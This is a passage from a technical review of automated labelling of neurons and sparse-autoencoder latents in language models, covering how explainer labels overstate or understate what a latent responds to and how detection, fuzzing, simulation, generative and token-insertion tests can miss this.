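In their observational mode, they treat a label as a claim that the neuron is active on everything the label covers and nothing else. To test whether a label was too broad, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit it and write a sentence around each one. To test whether it was too narrow, they searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fit the label. They checked the resulting sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid.

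Even for the best-scoring labels, the neurons were active on an average of only 64% of the strings that fit their labels (precision), and the labels covered an average of 50% of the strings that activated the neurons (recall). The F1 score was 0.56. Labels about the form of the text, such as its spelling, had a precision of 78%, compared with 62% for the rest.

Huang and colleagues give examples of labels that cover more than the neuron responds to:

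| Label | Active in | Silent in |
|---|---|---|
| "days of the week" | "every Wednesday evening" | "Thursday is usually reserved" |
| "years, specifically four-digit years" | "in 1959" | "in 2003" |
| "color-related words" | "shades of violet and pink" | "shades of magenta" |
| "the word 'most' and words related to comparison" | "for most people" | "the most talented artist" |

The label about "most" is the clearest case of an added concept. The neuron is active where "most" means a majority and inactive where it compares one artist with others, so the explainer seems to have taken the part about comparison from how the word is generally used. But two sentences aren't enough to establish what the neuron responds to. The label about years is too broad but not especially abstract, which is a different fault.

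These labels could score at least 0.8 because the score came from only ten excerpts, five with the strongest activations and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". The scorer can catch the error only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If a share $p$ of all excerpts contains it, the probability of this is

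$$1 - (1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

For $p$ = 0.1%, that is about 0.5%. Among the 300 neurons, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so a higher score did not indicate a more accurate label.

Huang and colleagues' intervention mode tests whether the model uses a neuron for the concept in its label. For example, GPT-2 XL correctly completes "The year after 2000 is" and "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron carries the year, copying its value from the prompt about 2000 into the prompt about 2023 should change the answer to 2001. The researchers made such swaps for groups of neurons with similar labels, covering numbers, verbs, locations and a few other concepts.

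On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen by labels about numbers had more effect than random ones, but neurons chosen because their activation tracked the relevant tokens had a much larger effect in every case. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the tokens accounted for 80% of the total effect. The neurons themselves may explain some of the labels' poor results, because no single neuron changed the model's answer on any task tested. Low recall has a similar explanation, since most of the activations that the labels missed were on unrelated text, as expected if a neuron mixes several concepts. The precision figure is therefore better evidence that labels are too broad.

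### Labels that are too narrow

The same small set of excerpts can also produce a label that is too narrow. Huang and colleagues read 100 labels that missed some activations, and at least six did not cover the opposite of the concept they named. One neuron was labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Its activations were much the same when they replaced each adjective with its antonym, for example changing "negligible impact" to "drastic impact". A label about how large or important something is would have been more abstract and more accurate.

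A label can be both too narrow and too broad. A neuron labelled "days of the week" was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on", and it was inactive on some days that did not follow "on". The explainer's label described what the marked words had in common but omitted the word before them.

SAE labels can also be too literal. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 to label latents in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They found that the strongest excerpts were often so similar that the explainer named the literal pattern they shared and missed the latent's more general function.

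So uniform excerpts don't favor abstract labels in themselves. They leave the choice open, and the explainer's habits and instructions then decide it.

### Wording that widens a label

Explainers sometimes name the right token and then add a description of where it appears. Boggust and colleagues give an example of a latent that their structured language describes completely with the string "54". The ordinary label also mentions the sequence 54, but describes it as "indicating a year, time, or numeric reference frequently associated with events". This plausibly describes text that contains "54", but a reader could conclude that the latent represents dates or quantities and expect it to be active on "1953" or "half past eight".

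The prompt affects how much an explainer adds. Boggust and colleagues compared two common prompts, both with GPT-4o-mini. The first gives the explainer five excerpts and asks it to complete the sentence "the main thing this neuron does is find". The second, from Neuronpedia, gives it 20 excerpts. The median label was 55 characters long with the first prompt and 139 with the second. When the explainer received different samples of a latent's activating text, the shorter labels matched 12% of the time and the longer ones never did. Some of this variation must be harmless rewording, but a particular detail in a label may depend on which excerpts the explainer received.

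Giving the explainer more text doesn't necessarily make its labels more specific. Liu and Deng cite earlier work in which more context led to vaguer labels, and they describe labels based on activating text as "often broad summaries of co-occurring text".

These additions can mislead people. In a study by Boggust and colleagues, 24 AI experts read labels and wrote phrases that should activate the latent, plus one that should narrowly fail to. One latent activates on variants of "expected to", and its label included the explanation that the phrase "is frequently used to indicate anticipation or prediction regarding future events or outcomes". One participant wrote "He does not know meaning of the phrase expected to" as the failing phrase, since it doesn't express anticipation, but it strongly activated the latent.

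However, detail about context is sometimes useful. One latent responds to days of the week within full sentences. Given the label "days of the week", many participants wrote single words, which activated it only slightly. Given the longer label "days of the week indicating specific events", they wrote fuller phrases that activated it more.

Vague connecting words also make labels too broad. More than 30% of the GPT-4 labels that Huang and colleagues examined contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could cover toppings or all Italian food. Others name a general concept and then a special case, such as "references to geographical locations, particularly related to Shanghai", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should be active on "Paris". A participant in the later study had the same difficulty with "reference to time, specifically indicating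 hours in the 'p.m.' format", taking it to mean any time in the evening and leaving out "p.m.", without which the latent would not respond.

Some latents may not have a short, accurate description. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) argues that a latent is interpretable if a person can intuitively tell which texts activate it, even if its meaning can't be stated briefly. An explainer that must describe such a latent in a short phrase may choose the nearest familiar concept.

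### What newer prompts change

Huang and colleagues' 2023 error rates don't carry over to current labels, because researchers now mostly label SAE latents instead of neurons. Explainers have also become more capable, although that may not help much if the excerpts fit both a token and a concept. Boggust and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with the stronger GPT-4o for 520 latents in GPT-2 small and measured "clarity", which is low when texts written to fit a label fail to activate the latent. Clarity rose from 0.45 to 0.59 with the five-excerpt prompt but only from 0.71 to 0.73 with the 20-excerpt prompt. They changed the model that evaluates the labels at the same time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a more capable explainer.

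Some newer prompts include text that does not activate the latent. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a prompt with ten activating and ten non-activating documents, from which the explainer must name the most specific property that only the activating ones share. How much this helps depends on which non-activating documents are chosen. For the "bank" latent, a useful one would mention a credit union without using the word "bank". If 2% of non-activating documents do this, a random sample of ten has only an 18% chance of including at least one. Most of the others will contain neither the word "bank" nor any mention of a financial institution, so they don't help show whether the latent follows the word or the concept. Researchers can instead choose close negatives, which are non-activating documents that resemble the activating ones. These are also useful for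 scoring.

Zhuo and colleagues instead give the explainer the five strongest activating excerpts and five random activating excerpts, each up to 64 tokens long. With the invented numbers for "bank", five random excerpts would include a non-financial use 67% of the time. They also list the ten tokens the latent most promotes and the ten it most suppresses, and allow the answer "Uninterpretable" when the evidence is incoherent.

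To make labels more precise, Zhuo and colleagues' prompt also bans certain kinds, including "xxx-related", "xxx tokens" and "xxx words". Banning "related" addresses one of the problems from 2023, but banning "xxx tokens" rules out "'bank' tokens", which would be a good label for the invented latent. The explainer can still write "bank", but a reader can't tell whether that means the string or the institution. One of their labels, "Binary search loop condition", belongs to a latent that is active only at the operator "<=" in code for a binary search. The label leaves out the operator, so a reader would expect the latent to be active on a binary search whose loop condition uses "<" instead. Zhuo and colleagues don't report whether it is.

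### Telling the explainer which layer a latent is in

Zhuo and colleagues also tell the explainer which layer the latent is in and what to expect there. According to their prompt, latents in shallow layers tend to represent particular words, syntax and formatting, those in middle layers represent abstract things like reasoning states and intent, and those in deep layers promote specific output. The sample labels for middle layers include "formal register", "step-by-step reasoning" and "uncertainty expression". They tell the explainer to treat this information as "a tiebreaker, not a constraint" and to override it when the other evidence is stronger.

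The expectation is reasonable in general, since studies of Gemma models have found that latents in the middle layers depend less on particular tokens. But excerpts often fit a token and a concept equally well, as the "bank" excerpts do. Suppose that a middle layer has 1,000 such latents, of which 600 are really concept-level and 400 token-level. An explainer that guesses at random will overstate 200 of the token-level latents and give 300 of the concept-level ones a label that is too narrow. An explainer that always uses the expectation to break ties will label all 1,000 as concepts. It will make 400 errors instead of 500, but all 400 will be overstatements, twice as many as with random guessing.

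The bias would also distort any study that uses labels to locate abstract latents. Boggust and colleagues counted the kinds of terms in their structured labels to measure how abstraction changes with depth, and found more abstract terms in later layers. They list only activating excerpts as the explainer's evidence. If the explainer had also been given an expectation for each depth, the labels could have reproduced it whether or not it was true.

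Zhuo and colleagues use their labels to study Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer has 128 sub-networks called experts and sends each token to eight of them. Researchers disagree about whether experts specialize in subjects or in surface properties such as token identity, so Zhuo and colleagues collected the labels of the latents that each expert mainly drives. They describe one expert at layer 30 of 48 as a Java expert because 86.7% of the labels sampled for it concern Java development. If the explainer tends to name topics rather than tokens, the labels would make experts look more like subject specialists than they are.

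Some evidence suggests that the tendency is not overwhelming. GPT-5.5 grouped the 128 experts of layer 30 by their labels and put 21 of them in a group for "text form", which covers punctuation, delimiters, document structure and similar matters. Only the computing group was larger. The explainer must therefore have given many latents labels about formatting, even in a layer well past the model's shallow layers.

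Zhuo and colleagues don't compare labels written with and without the layer information, so their results can't show how much it affects the explainer's choice when a token label and a concept label both fit. Labelling the same latents from the same excerpts, but with different layer numbers, would test this. If "the word 'perhaps'" became "uncertainty expression" when the stated layer changed from 4 to 24, the abstraction would have come from the layer number in the prompt.

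## Do the usual scores catch an overstated label?

The usual scores often miss an overstated label because they test it mainly on text where the overstatement makes no difference. In detection, for example, the scorer has to tell texts that activate the latent from random texts that don't. The scorer can still do this well with a label that is far too broad, since few random texts concern the label's topic.

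### An overstated label that scores 88%

Suppose an explainer gives the label "finance" to the invented latent that is active on every use of "bank". In a test with invented numbers, 50 texts activate the latent, of which 40 are financial and ten are about river banks, blood banks and so on. The other 50 are random texts that don't activate it, and two of them are financial. A scorer that follows the label accepts 40 of the activating texts (80%) and rejects 48 of the random ones (96%). The average of these percentages, called balanced accuracy, is 88%.

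Now replace the random texts with 50 financial texts that don't contain the word "bank". The scorer accepts 48 of them and rejects two (4%), so balanced accuracy falls to 42%, which is worse than guessing. More accurate labels do equally well on both tests:

| Label | Activating texts accepted | Random texts accepted | Score | Financial texts without "bank" accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
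| The word "bank" | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 100% | 0 of 50 | 100% |
| "Bank" in financial text | 40 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 90% | 0 of 50 | 90% |
| Finance | 40 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 88% | 48 of 50 | 42% |

If a label fits a share $r$ of the activating texts and a share $q$ of the others, its balanced accuracy is

$$\frac{r + (1 - q)}{2}$$

Widening the label from "'bank' in financial text" to "finance" leaves $r$ at 80% and raises $q$ from 0 to 4%, which lowers the score by two points. That drop would go unnoticed, because the score varies by about three points from sample to sample with 50 texts of each kind. The drop is smaller for rarer topics, at half a point for one that appears in 1% of random text.

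The label "finance" loses most of its points on the ten activating texts that aren't financial, and some tests leave such texts out. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of detection that compares a latent's top-activating texts with random ones. If the top texts are all financial, "finance" scores 98%.

Testing a label on random texts can overrate it, even though they are closer to what a model usually reads, because the test has equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts and ordinary text doesn't. Suppose a latent is active only on the word "bank", which appears in 100 out of 100,000 excerpts, and that 80 of those excerpts are financial, as are 4% of the rest. The label "finance" would score 88% on the test, because it is right about 80% of the activating texts and 96% of the others. But it fits 4,076 of the 100,000 excerpts,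 and the latent is active on only 80 of those, or 2%.

The other two common scores, simulation and fuzzing, are computed token by token, so they can penalize the label "finance" for covering words like "loan". Suppose a latent is active only on "bank" in a 32-token excerpt that contains three other financial words. In simulation, a scorer that predicts equal activity on all four financial words gets a correlation of 0.48 with the latent's real activity, compared with 1 for a scorer that predicts activity only on "bank". In fuzzing, an incorrect mark placed at random lands on one of the other financial words about 10% of the time, which lowers the label's score by about five points.

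Simulation penalizes a label less when it names the right token but omits a restriction on context. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open-source labelling software, gave the example in 2024 of a latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". If the label is just "stop", the scorer can predict activity on every "stop" and still get a high correlation. EleutherAI concluded that its own scores were also higher for labels that cover all of a latent's activations than for labels that exclude everything else, and that random counterexamples are "a weak signal for precision". Its scorer was also very bad at recognizing incorrect marks in fuzzing, even though they were on random tokens.

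### Models with random weights

Heap and colleagues tested whether scores can distinguish a model that has learned something from one that hasn't. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several altered versions of each:

- In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals.
- Another version was the same but kept the trained token vectors.
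- A third used the model's actual weights from before training began.
- The control kept the trained weights but replaced the vector for each token with fresh random noise every time the token appeared.

They sampled 100 latents from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B both to write labels and to score them, mainly by fuzzing. Each score is an AUROC, the probability that the scorer ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

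The random models scored much closer to the trained model than to the control, which stayed near 0.5. In Pythia-6.9B, the curves for the trained and random models overlap across the layers. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers. Results were similar with detection instead of fuzzing, and with SAEs trained on ten times as much text.

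The control supports the idea that random models score well because they still represent each token consistently. Fresh noise each time a token occurs removes this consistency, and the scores fall to chance even though the rest of the network is fully trained. Heap and colleagues also suggest that language may itself consist of many rarely active features, and that a random network preserves or strengthens this structure. They found some support for both possibilities in small artificial experiments and left open which matters more.

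They also calculated the entropy of each latent's activation over tokens, which is low when a latent follows one or a few tokens. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. So the trained and random models' latents differed in a way that the label scores did not show. High entropy doesn't establish abstraction either, since the control's latents had the highest entropy of all and were nearly impossible to label.

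These results show that a high score is not evidence of an abstract latent, but they don't show that the labels were overstated. A latent in a random model that is active only on "color" should get a high score if its label is "the word 'color'". The score measures how well a label fits a latent, and simple latents are easy to label accurately. Keeping only the best-scoring latents may therefore leave a large share of token-level ones.

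Heap and colleagues describe the latents from trained models as more complex and abstract, especially in later layers, and they explicitly reject the conclusion that trained models lack abstract latents. The results don't show such a lack, because a trained and a random model can have the same average score if one has well-labelled latents for ideas and the other has them for words.

### SAEs with random parts

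Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the SAE instead. Their main experiments use layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds:

| SAE | What stays random | What training can change |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | The directions that rebuild the activation | The encoder |
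| Soft-frozen decoder | The same directions, approximately | The encoder, and the directions within a limit |
| Frozen encoder | The directions that determine when each latent is active | The activation thresholds and the decoder |

For each of 200 latents, GPT-4o-mini wrote a label based on up to 15 top-activating texts. It then used the label to classify 50 activating and 50 random non-activating texts, the same design as in the "bank" example. For BatchTopK, one type of SAE, average accuracy was 0.90 with full training and 0.88 with the soft-frozen decoder (the paper's abstract gives 0.87). With the frozen encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

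The soft-frozen result is less damaging to SAEs than it sounds. Labels describe when a latent is active, which depends on the encoder, and training could change the encoder freely. The decoder directions weren't very random either. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. That limit still allows a similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful direction at a right angle to the starting point, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

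The frozen encoder is a better test of labels because each latent responds to a random direction. It scored clearly worse, so the test detects some of what training adds. But a substantial minority of its latents still had labels that would pass a casual check. Similarly, in the BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, annotators found patterns in the top sentences for most random directions.

Korznikov and colleagues give examples of high-scoring labels from SAEs with frozen parts, including "time-related expressions indicating future events and deadlines" and "terms related to measurements and quantities". They say these latents represent abstract concepts. The scores don't show this, for the same reason that 88% doesn't show that the "bank" latent represents finance. A latent that activates on "miles", "kg" and a few other units could score well with the measurements label, since most random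 texts contain no measurements.

Korznikov and colleagues found similar results when they used single latents to classify texts by topic, sentiment or language. The best latent from an SAE with a frozen decoder was sometimes as accurate as the best from a fully trained one. They point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. An auditor who searches a large set of labels for "deception" and picks the one with the best score could also end up with a chance match.

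### Scores for individual labels

Both of these studies compare averages over 100 or more latents. Scores for individual labels are much less stable. Van der Ben and colleagues found this by repeatedly scoring about 250 latents in each of Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, varying the source of the text, the random draw of activating examples, the explainer, and the wording of the label.

They measured stability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. The correlation is 1 if every latent keeps the same score and around 0 if the scores are no more consistent than chance. They treat values below 0.5 as poor.

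| What changed | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus | Fuzzing, Pythia | Fuzzing, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw of examples | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Wording of the label | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

For simulation, the measure was slightly below zero when the draw of examples changed. Low values don't necessarily mean that every score moved a lot, since the measure also falls when latents differ little in quality. But for simulation and detection, the ten best-scoring latents in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict, or less. So a rule such as "trust labels that score above 0.8" would select different labels depending on which examples the researcher drew.

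Average scores were steadier, with the mean detection score for Pythia-160M staying between 0.66 and 0.69 across four very different sources of text, including Wikipedia and computer code. This makes the averages in the two studies of random baselines more trustworthy than any single score in them. Heap and colleagues relied on fuzzing most, so its sensitivity to wording is a concern for their results, but a less serious one because they got similar results with detection.

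Van der Ben and colleagues tested only whether scores are consistent, not whether they are right. A perfectly consistent test with random negatives would score the label "finance" at 88% every time.

### Testing labels with close negatives

The financial texts that reduced the score for "finance" to 42% are close negatives. If 4% of random texts are financial, a researcher would have to search about 1,250 texts to find 50 financial ones. Finding 50 texts on a topic that appears in 0.1% of texts would mean searching about 50,000.

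In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) argue that automatic labels tend to be too broad and to overlook latents that respond to several unrelated things. They select negative examples by similarity, and report that these close negatives are better at showing that a label is wrong and that testing with them reveals biases in existing labelling methods.

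In the "bank" example, such a test leaves the correct label at 100% but lowers "finance" from 88% to 42%. The researcher chose difficult texts, and their difficulty affects the score as much as the label does. The 42% is therefore useful for comparing labels on the same texts, but it doesn't estimate how often "finance" is wrong in ordinary text.

The result also depends on which texts count as similar. Testing whether "finance" is too broad takes texts on the same topic without the word. For the latent that requires "don't" or "won't", we can test whether "stop" is too broad by using texts with "stop" in other contexts. A search for texts with a similar overall meaning would probably find many of the first kind but could miss the second.

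EleutherAI also tried taking close negatives from texts that activate a neighboring latent, meaning one with a similar decoder direction. For example, texts that activate a "credit union" latent could serve as counterexamples for "bank". But neighboring latents are often active on the same text. A text about a credit union may well mention a bank too, in which case it isn't a counterexample. EleutherAI had not fully solved this problem and treated its results as preliminary.

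Close negatives can also lower the score of a label that names the right concept. Chanin and colleagues found a latent for words starting with S that doesn't activate on "short", because a more specific latent activates instead. "Short" would be a close negative for "words starting with S", so the label would lose points for a gap in the latent's coverage. The lower score is still a useful warning to anyone who relies on the label to predict when the latent is active, but it doesn't show that the explainer mistook a token for a concept.

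Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi also change how the explainer writes labels. They replace the free-form phrase with a structured label with separate components, which suits latents whose several unrelated meanings are hard to cover in one phrase. Their explainer also refines its labels repeatedly, using a tree-based method. They report that both changes improve label quality.

### Scoring labels with generated text

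Another approach is to generate texts that fit the label and check whether they activate the latent, as Huang and colleagues did to measure the precision of neuron labels. Detection starts with texts that activate the latent and checks whether the label fits them, whereas generating texts from the label makes it possible to test any part of what the label covers.

Suppose a model writes ten short texts about finance and three contain the word "bank". The label "finance" scores 30%, while "the word 'bank'" scores 100%. The other seven texts are effectively close negatives that nobody had to search for. Detection with random negatives included only two financial texts without "bank" among its 100 texts.

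EleutherAI tried this with 300 labels for latents in GPT-2, asking a model to write ten texts for each label. For a significant fraction of the labels, the texts did not activate the latent. EleutherAI suggested that some labels lacked essential context, but also that the model writing the texts might not have been good enough. A low score therefore doesn't by itself show that a label is too broad.

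In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested labels for two layers in each of three models. The default labels on Neuronpedia, written by GPT-4o-mini, had a generative accuracy between 16% and 38%, so texts written to fit them usually failed to activate the latent. Labels that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for the same latents scored between 19% and 56%. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the 90% that Korznikov and colleagues report for detection, since the SAEs differ and guessing gives 50% in detection but close to zero in generative accuracy.

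One latent in Gemma-2-9B had the default label "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A text about buttons and classes in a web page fits this label well, but it did not activate the latent. A text about the programming language Dart, naming specific files and classes, produced an activation of 136; the previous recorded maximum was 81. The default label may have been accurate for the excerpts given to the explainer, but it covered far more than the latent responds to.

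He and colleagues used this kind of feedback to train an explainer. It proposes several labels for a latent, and another model writes texts for each. Training then favors labels whose texts activate the latent over plausible ones whose texts activate it less. The trained explainer had the highest generative accuracy in all six comparisons, between 27% and 58%, though this is partly expected because its training goal is so similar to the test. In a related approach, described in *SAGE* (2025), the explainer proposes several labels, designs experiments to test them, and revises them based on the activations.

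Generation can lose its advantage when a label is scored by the highest activation across several texts. In training, He and colleagues score labels this way. If 30% of texts about finance contain "bank", there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten such texts does. For a latent that responds to the word "bank", the label "finance" would then usually score about as well as "the word 'bank'". Scoring by the share of texts that activate the latent avoids this.

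The texts a model writes also tend to be typical examples. If it is asked for sentences about financial institutions, most of them will probably mention banks, so the label "financial institutions" will score well even if the feature responds only to the word "bank". Asking for varied examples, or for some that avoid the most obvious words, makes the test stricter.

Generation can also miss an overstatement when the label names the trigger token. He and colleagues' own explainer described one latent as responding to "titles of films that include the word 'Hates'", with a focus on provocative or humorous themes. Every text that fits this label contains "Hates", so the latent could be active on all such texts even if it doesn't respond to films or humor. Testing this would require a text that contains "Hates" but isn't about films, and another about a provocative film title without the word.

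Generation also doesn't penalize labels for being too narrow. EleutherAI notes that a model asked to write texts for "stop" might write only sentences with "don't stop" and never test "won't stop". A label that mentions only "don't" would score perfectly, although it misses half of the pattern. Detection is better at catching this, provided its activating texts come from the latent's whole activation range and not just the top.

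## What happens when trigger tokens are inserted, removed or replaced?

Another way to test a label is to edit a text and see how the latent's activation changes. In one large experiment, inserting a few trigger tokens into ordinary text raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the latents that had seemed to represent reasoning. This is evidence that those latents don't represent reasoning. The same result would not count against the label "watermelon", because inserting the word also introduces the concept.

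### Editing the text or editing the model

Researchers use the word "ablation" for two different operations. One is deleting tokens from the input, which tests whether a latent still activates without them. The other is switching off the latent inside the model while leaving the input unchanged, which tests what the model uses the latent for.

Cho and colleagues switched off single-token latents. Wherever a latent was active, they subtracted its contribution from the model's activation $a$:

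$$a' = a - f\,w$$

Here $f$ is the latent's strength at that position and $w$ is its decoder direction. They then let the model finish its computation and measured how highly it scored the latent's own token as the next token. For comparison, they did the same with other latents of similar strength. Switching off the single-token latents reduced the score significantly more than switching off the others in 178 of the 208 layers tested across five models.

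The effects are often small. For latents that follow ordinary nouns, the average drop in score was 0.063, which reduces the odds of the noun by about 6% relative to a token whose score doesn't change. For latents that follow numbers, the average drop was 0.522, which reduces the odds by about 41%. The effect also depends on the SAE. With LlamaScope, a public set of SAEs for Llama models, the token's rank in the edited layer's own prediction stayed within twice its earlier value for 96% to 98% of latents. With SAEs for the two Gemma-2 models, it stayed within that range for 62% to 71%.

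A latent can activate consistently on a token even if it has little effect on the model's output. Labels mostly describe the text that activates a latent, so editing the text tests them more directly than editing the model does.

### Four edits to a text

Suppose a latent is often active on "doctor" and its label is "medical professionals". It might really respond to the string "doctor", to that string only in medical text, or to medical professionals under any name. Each of four edits gives some information about which is right:

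| Edit | Edited text | String "doctor" | "Doctor" in medical text | Medical professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert the token | "The train doctor leaves at noon" | Active | Silent | Probably active |
| Delete the token | "The examined her knee" | Silent | Silent | Uncertain |
| Swap in a synonym | "The physician examined her knee" | Silent | Silent | Active |
| Use another sense | "He tried to doctor the accounts" | Active | Silent | Silent |

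Inserting a token tests whether it is sufficient to activate the latent. This can show that the latent also needs a medical context, but it does little to show whether the latent responds to the string "doctor" or to the concept, since the word normally refers to a medical professional even in an odd sentence.

Deletion tests whether the token is necessary for the latent to activate. A latent for the string must stop activating when the token is deleted. A latent for the concept might also stop, because deletion removes the position where it was active, or it might activate on another word that still implies a doctor, such as "examined". Deletion is more informative when the rest of the text makes the concept obvious.

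The other two edits separate the token from its meaning. One replaces the token with a synonym, and the other uses the same token in a different sense. Neither is conclusive alone. A latent that responds to a list of words could have both "doctor" and "physician" on its list, and some words, such as "watermelon", have no common synonym to test.

A latent can also become inactive for reasons unrelated to its label. A TopK SAE allows only a fixed number of latents to be active, so if an edit activates new ones, others must become inactive. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) studies these losses by adding compatible adjectives to a prompt about a noun and counting how many of the original latents become inactive, although the noun is still there. It then measures each lost latent's pre-activation, the value the encoder computes before it sets small values to zero. A pre-activation near zero indicates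 that the latent's direction is only weakly present, and a strongly negative one suggests that something is suppressing it.

Checking the pre-activation would also help with synonyms. If replacing "doctor" with "physician" leaves the latent just below its threshold, the latent may well represent the concept but respond less strongly to a rarer word. A pre-activation far below the threshold would be better evidence that the latent depends on the string "doctor".

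### Inserting reasoning words into ordinary text

*Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026, preprint) uses token insertion to test a common way of finding reasoning latents. Researchers compare text with and without step-by-step reasoning, pick the latents whose activation differs most, and interpret them as representing reasoning. But reasoning text also contains more words like "wait", "but" and "let", so a latent for one of these words could also be picked this way.

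The reasoning texts came from two datasets, one with 1,000 difficult mathematics problems and the other with 6,000 questions on many subjects, both with written-out reasoning. The ordinary text came from the Pile. Ma and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts of up to 64 tokens from each source and recorded each latent's highest activation in each excerpt. They then calculated Cohen's d, the difference between the average for reasoning text and the average for ordinary text, divided by the typical spread within each group:

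$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_{\text{ordinary}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

The 100 latents with the highest d became the candidates.

The experiments use 22 configurations. The 14 main ones cover three layers in each of Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B and one layer in DeepSeek's Llama model, with two datasets for each layer. Six more use Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-2B. The last two repeat one of the Gemma-3-4B experiments with other ways of ranking the candidates.

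For each candidate, Ma and colleagues ranked tokens by the latent's average activation on them in reasoning text, and did the same for sequences of two and three tokens. They compared 500 ordinary excerpts with 500 into which they had inserted some of the highest-ranked tokens or sequences. They tried eight ways of doing this:

- Four methods use three of the top ten tokens. They put them at the start, scatter them through the text, substitute them for random words, or write them as a list with commas.
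- Two methods insert short sequences at random positions, either two of the top 20 pairs or one of the top ten triples.
- Two methods insert tokens together with words that often precede them.

They calculated Cohen's d again, this time between excerpts with and without the insertion, and classified each latent by its largest effect across the eight methods. The averages here give the 14 main configurations equal weight:

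| Class | Effect of insertion (d) | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | At least 0.8 | 23–66% | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 6–16% | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 14–25% | 18% |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2, or not significant | 10–55% | 26% |

The 45% to 90% figure combines the first three classes. Including the third is generous, since an effect of 0.2 is small. If activations were normally distributed with equal spread, an excerpt with the insertion would have the higher activation in 56% of random pairs at an effect of 0.2, compared with 50% for no effect and 71% for an effect of 0.8. If only the first two classes count, the range is 29% to 75%.

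The abstract gives the 45% to 90% range for all 22 configurations, but four of the eight additional ones fall outside it. With candidates from general questions, 43% responded in each of the two Gemma-2 models, and 95% and 96% responded in the two experiments with alternative rankings. With candidates from mathematics, the Gemma-2 figures were 46% and 56%. Only 1% to 8% of the Gemma-2 candidates were in the large-effect class, so the strong effects in Gemma-3 don't carry over to Gemma-2.

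### A latent for "wait", step by step

Ma and colleagues give "wait" as an example of a word that could make a latent look like a reasoning latent. Suppose a latent activates at 10 whenever an excerpt contains "wait" and at 0 otherwise, and that "wait" occurs in 30% of reasoning excerpts and 2% of ordinary ones. The average activation is then 3.0 for reasoning text and 0.2 for ordinary text. The pooled standard deviation is 3.4, so d is about 0.83. This would be similar to the real candidates, whose average d was between 0.68 and 1.04 in the main configurations.

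In the next step, "wait" turns out to be the latent's top token. Inserting it into 500 ordinary excerpts raises the average activation from 0.2 to 10. Every excerpt with the insertion has the same activation, so the pooled standard deviation is only 1.0 and d is about 9.9. Ma and colleagues' procedure would classify the latent as token-driven, which is correct because the word activates it even in text with no reasoning.

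But the token-driven class is much broader than this example. Two other invented latents would also be in it:

| Latent | Ordinary excerpts active before insertion | After insertion | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" in any text | 2% | 100% | 9.9 |
| "Wait" in some contexts | 2% | 29% | 0.8 |
| "But" in any text | 40% | 100% | 1.7 |

The second latent is inactive in 71% of the excerpts that contain its trigger word. The word helps activate it but is usually not enough, so it is better described as a token-in-context latent. For the weakest class, the insertion would only have to raise the share of active excerpts from 2% to 6%. The third latent activates exactly when its token is present, but its effect is much smaller than the first's because many ordinary excerpts already contain "but".

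In the real experiments, the average of each candidate's largest effect was between 0.52 and 1.47, depending on the configuration. Few of the candidates can therefore have behaved like the first latent. Many could have behaved like the second or third, but Cohen's d doesn't distinguish between those two. The share of excerpts in which the inserted token activates the latent would measure more directly whether the token is sufficient.

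In all seven combinations of model and layer, the candidates from general questions had more of their activation concentrated on a few tokens than those from mathematics. Yet in six of the seven, fewer of them were in the large-effect class. At layer 17 of Gemma-3-4B, for example, about twice as many candidates from general questions as from mathematics had most of their activation on 30 tokens, but 46 general candidates had large effects, compared with 58 from mathematics. This may be because the general candidates respond to words such as "I" and "need", which are so common in ordinary text that inserting another one changes little. Ma and colleagues don't test this explanation.

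### What insertion can show about labels

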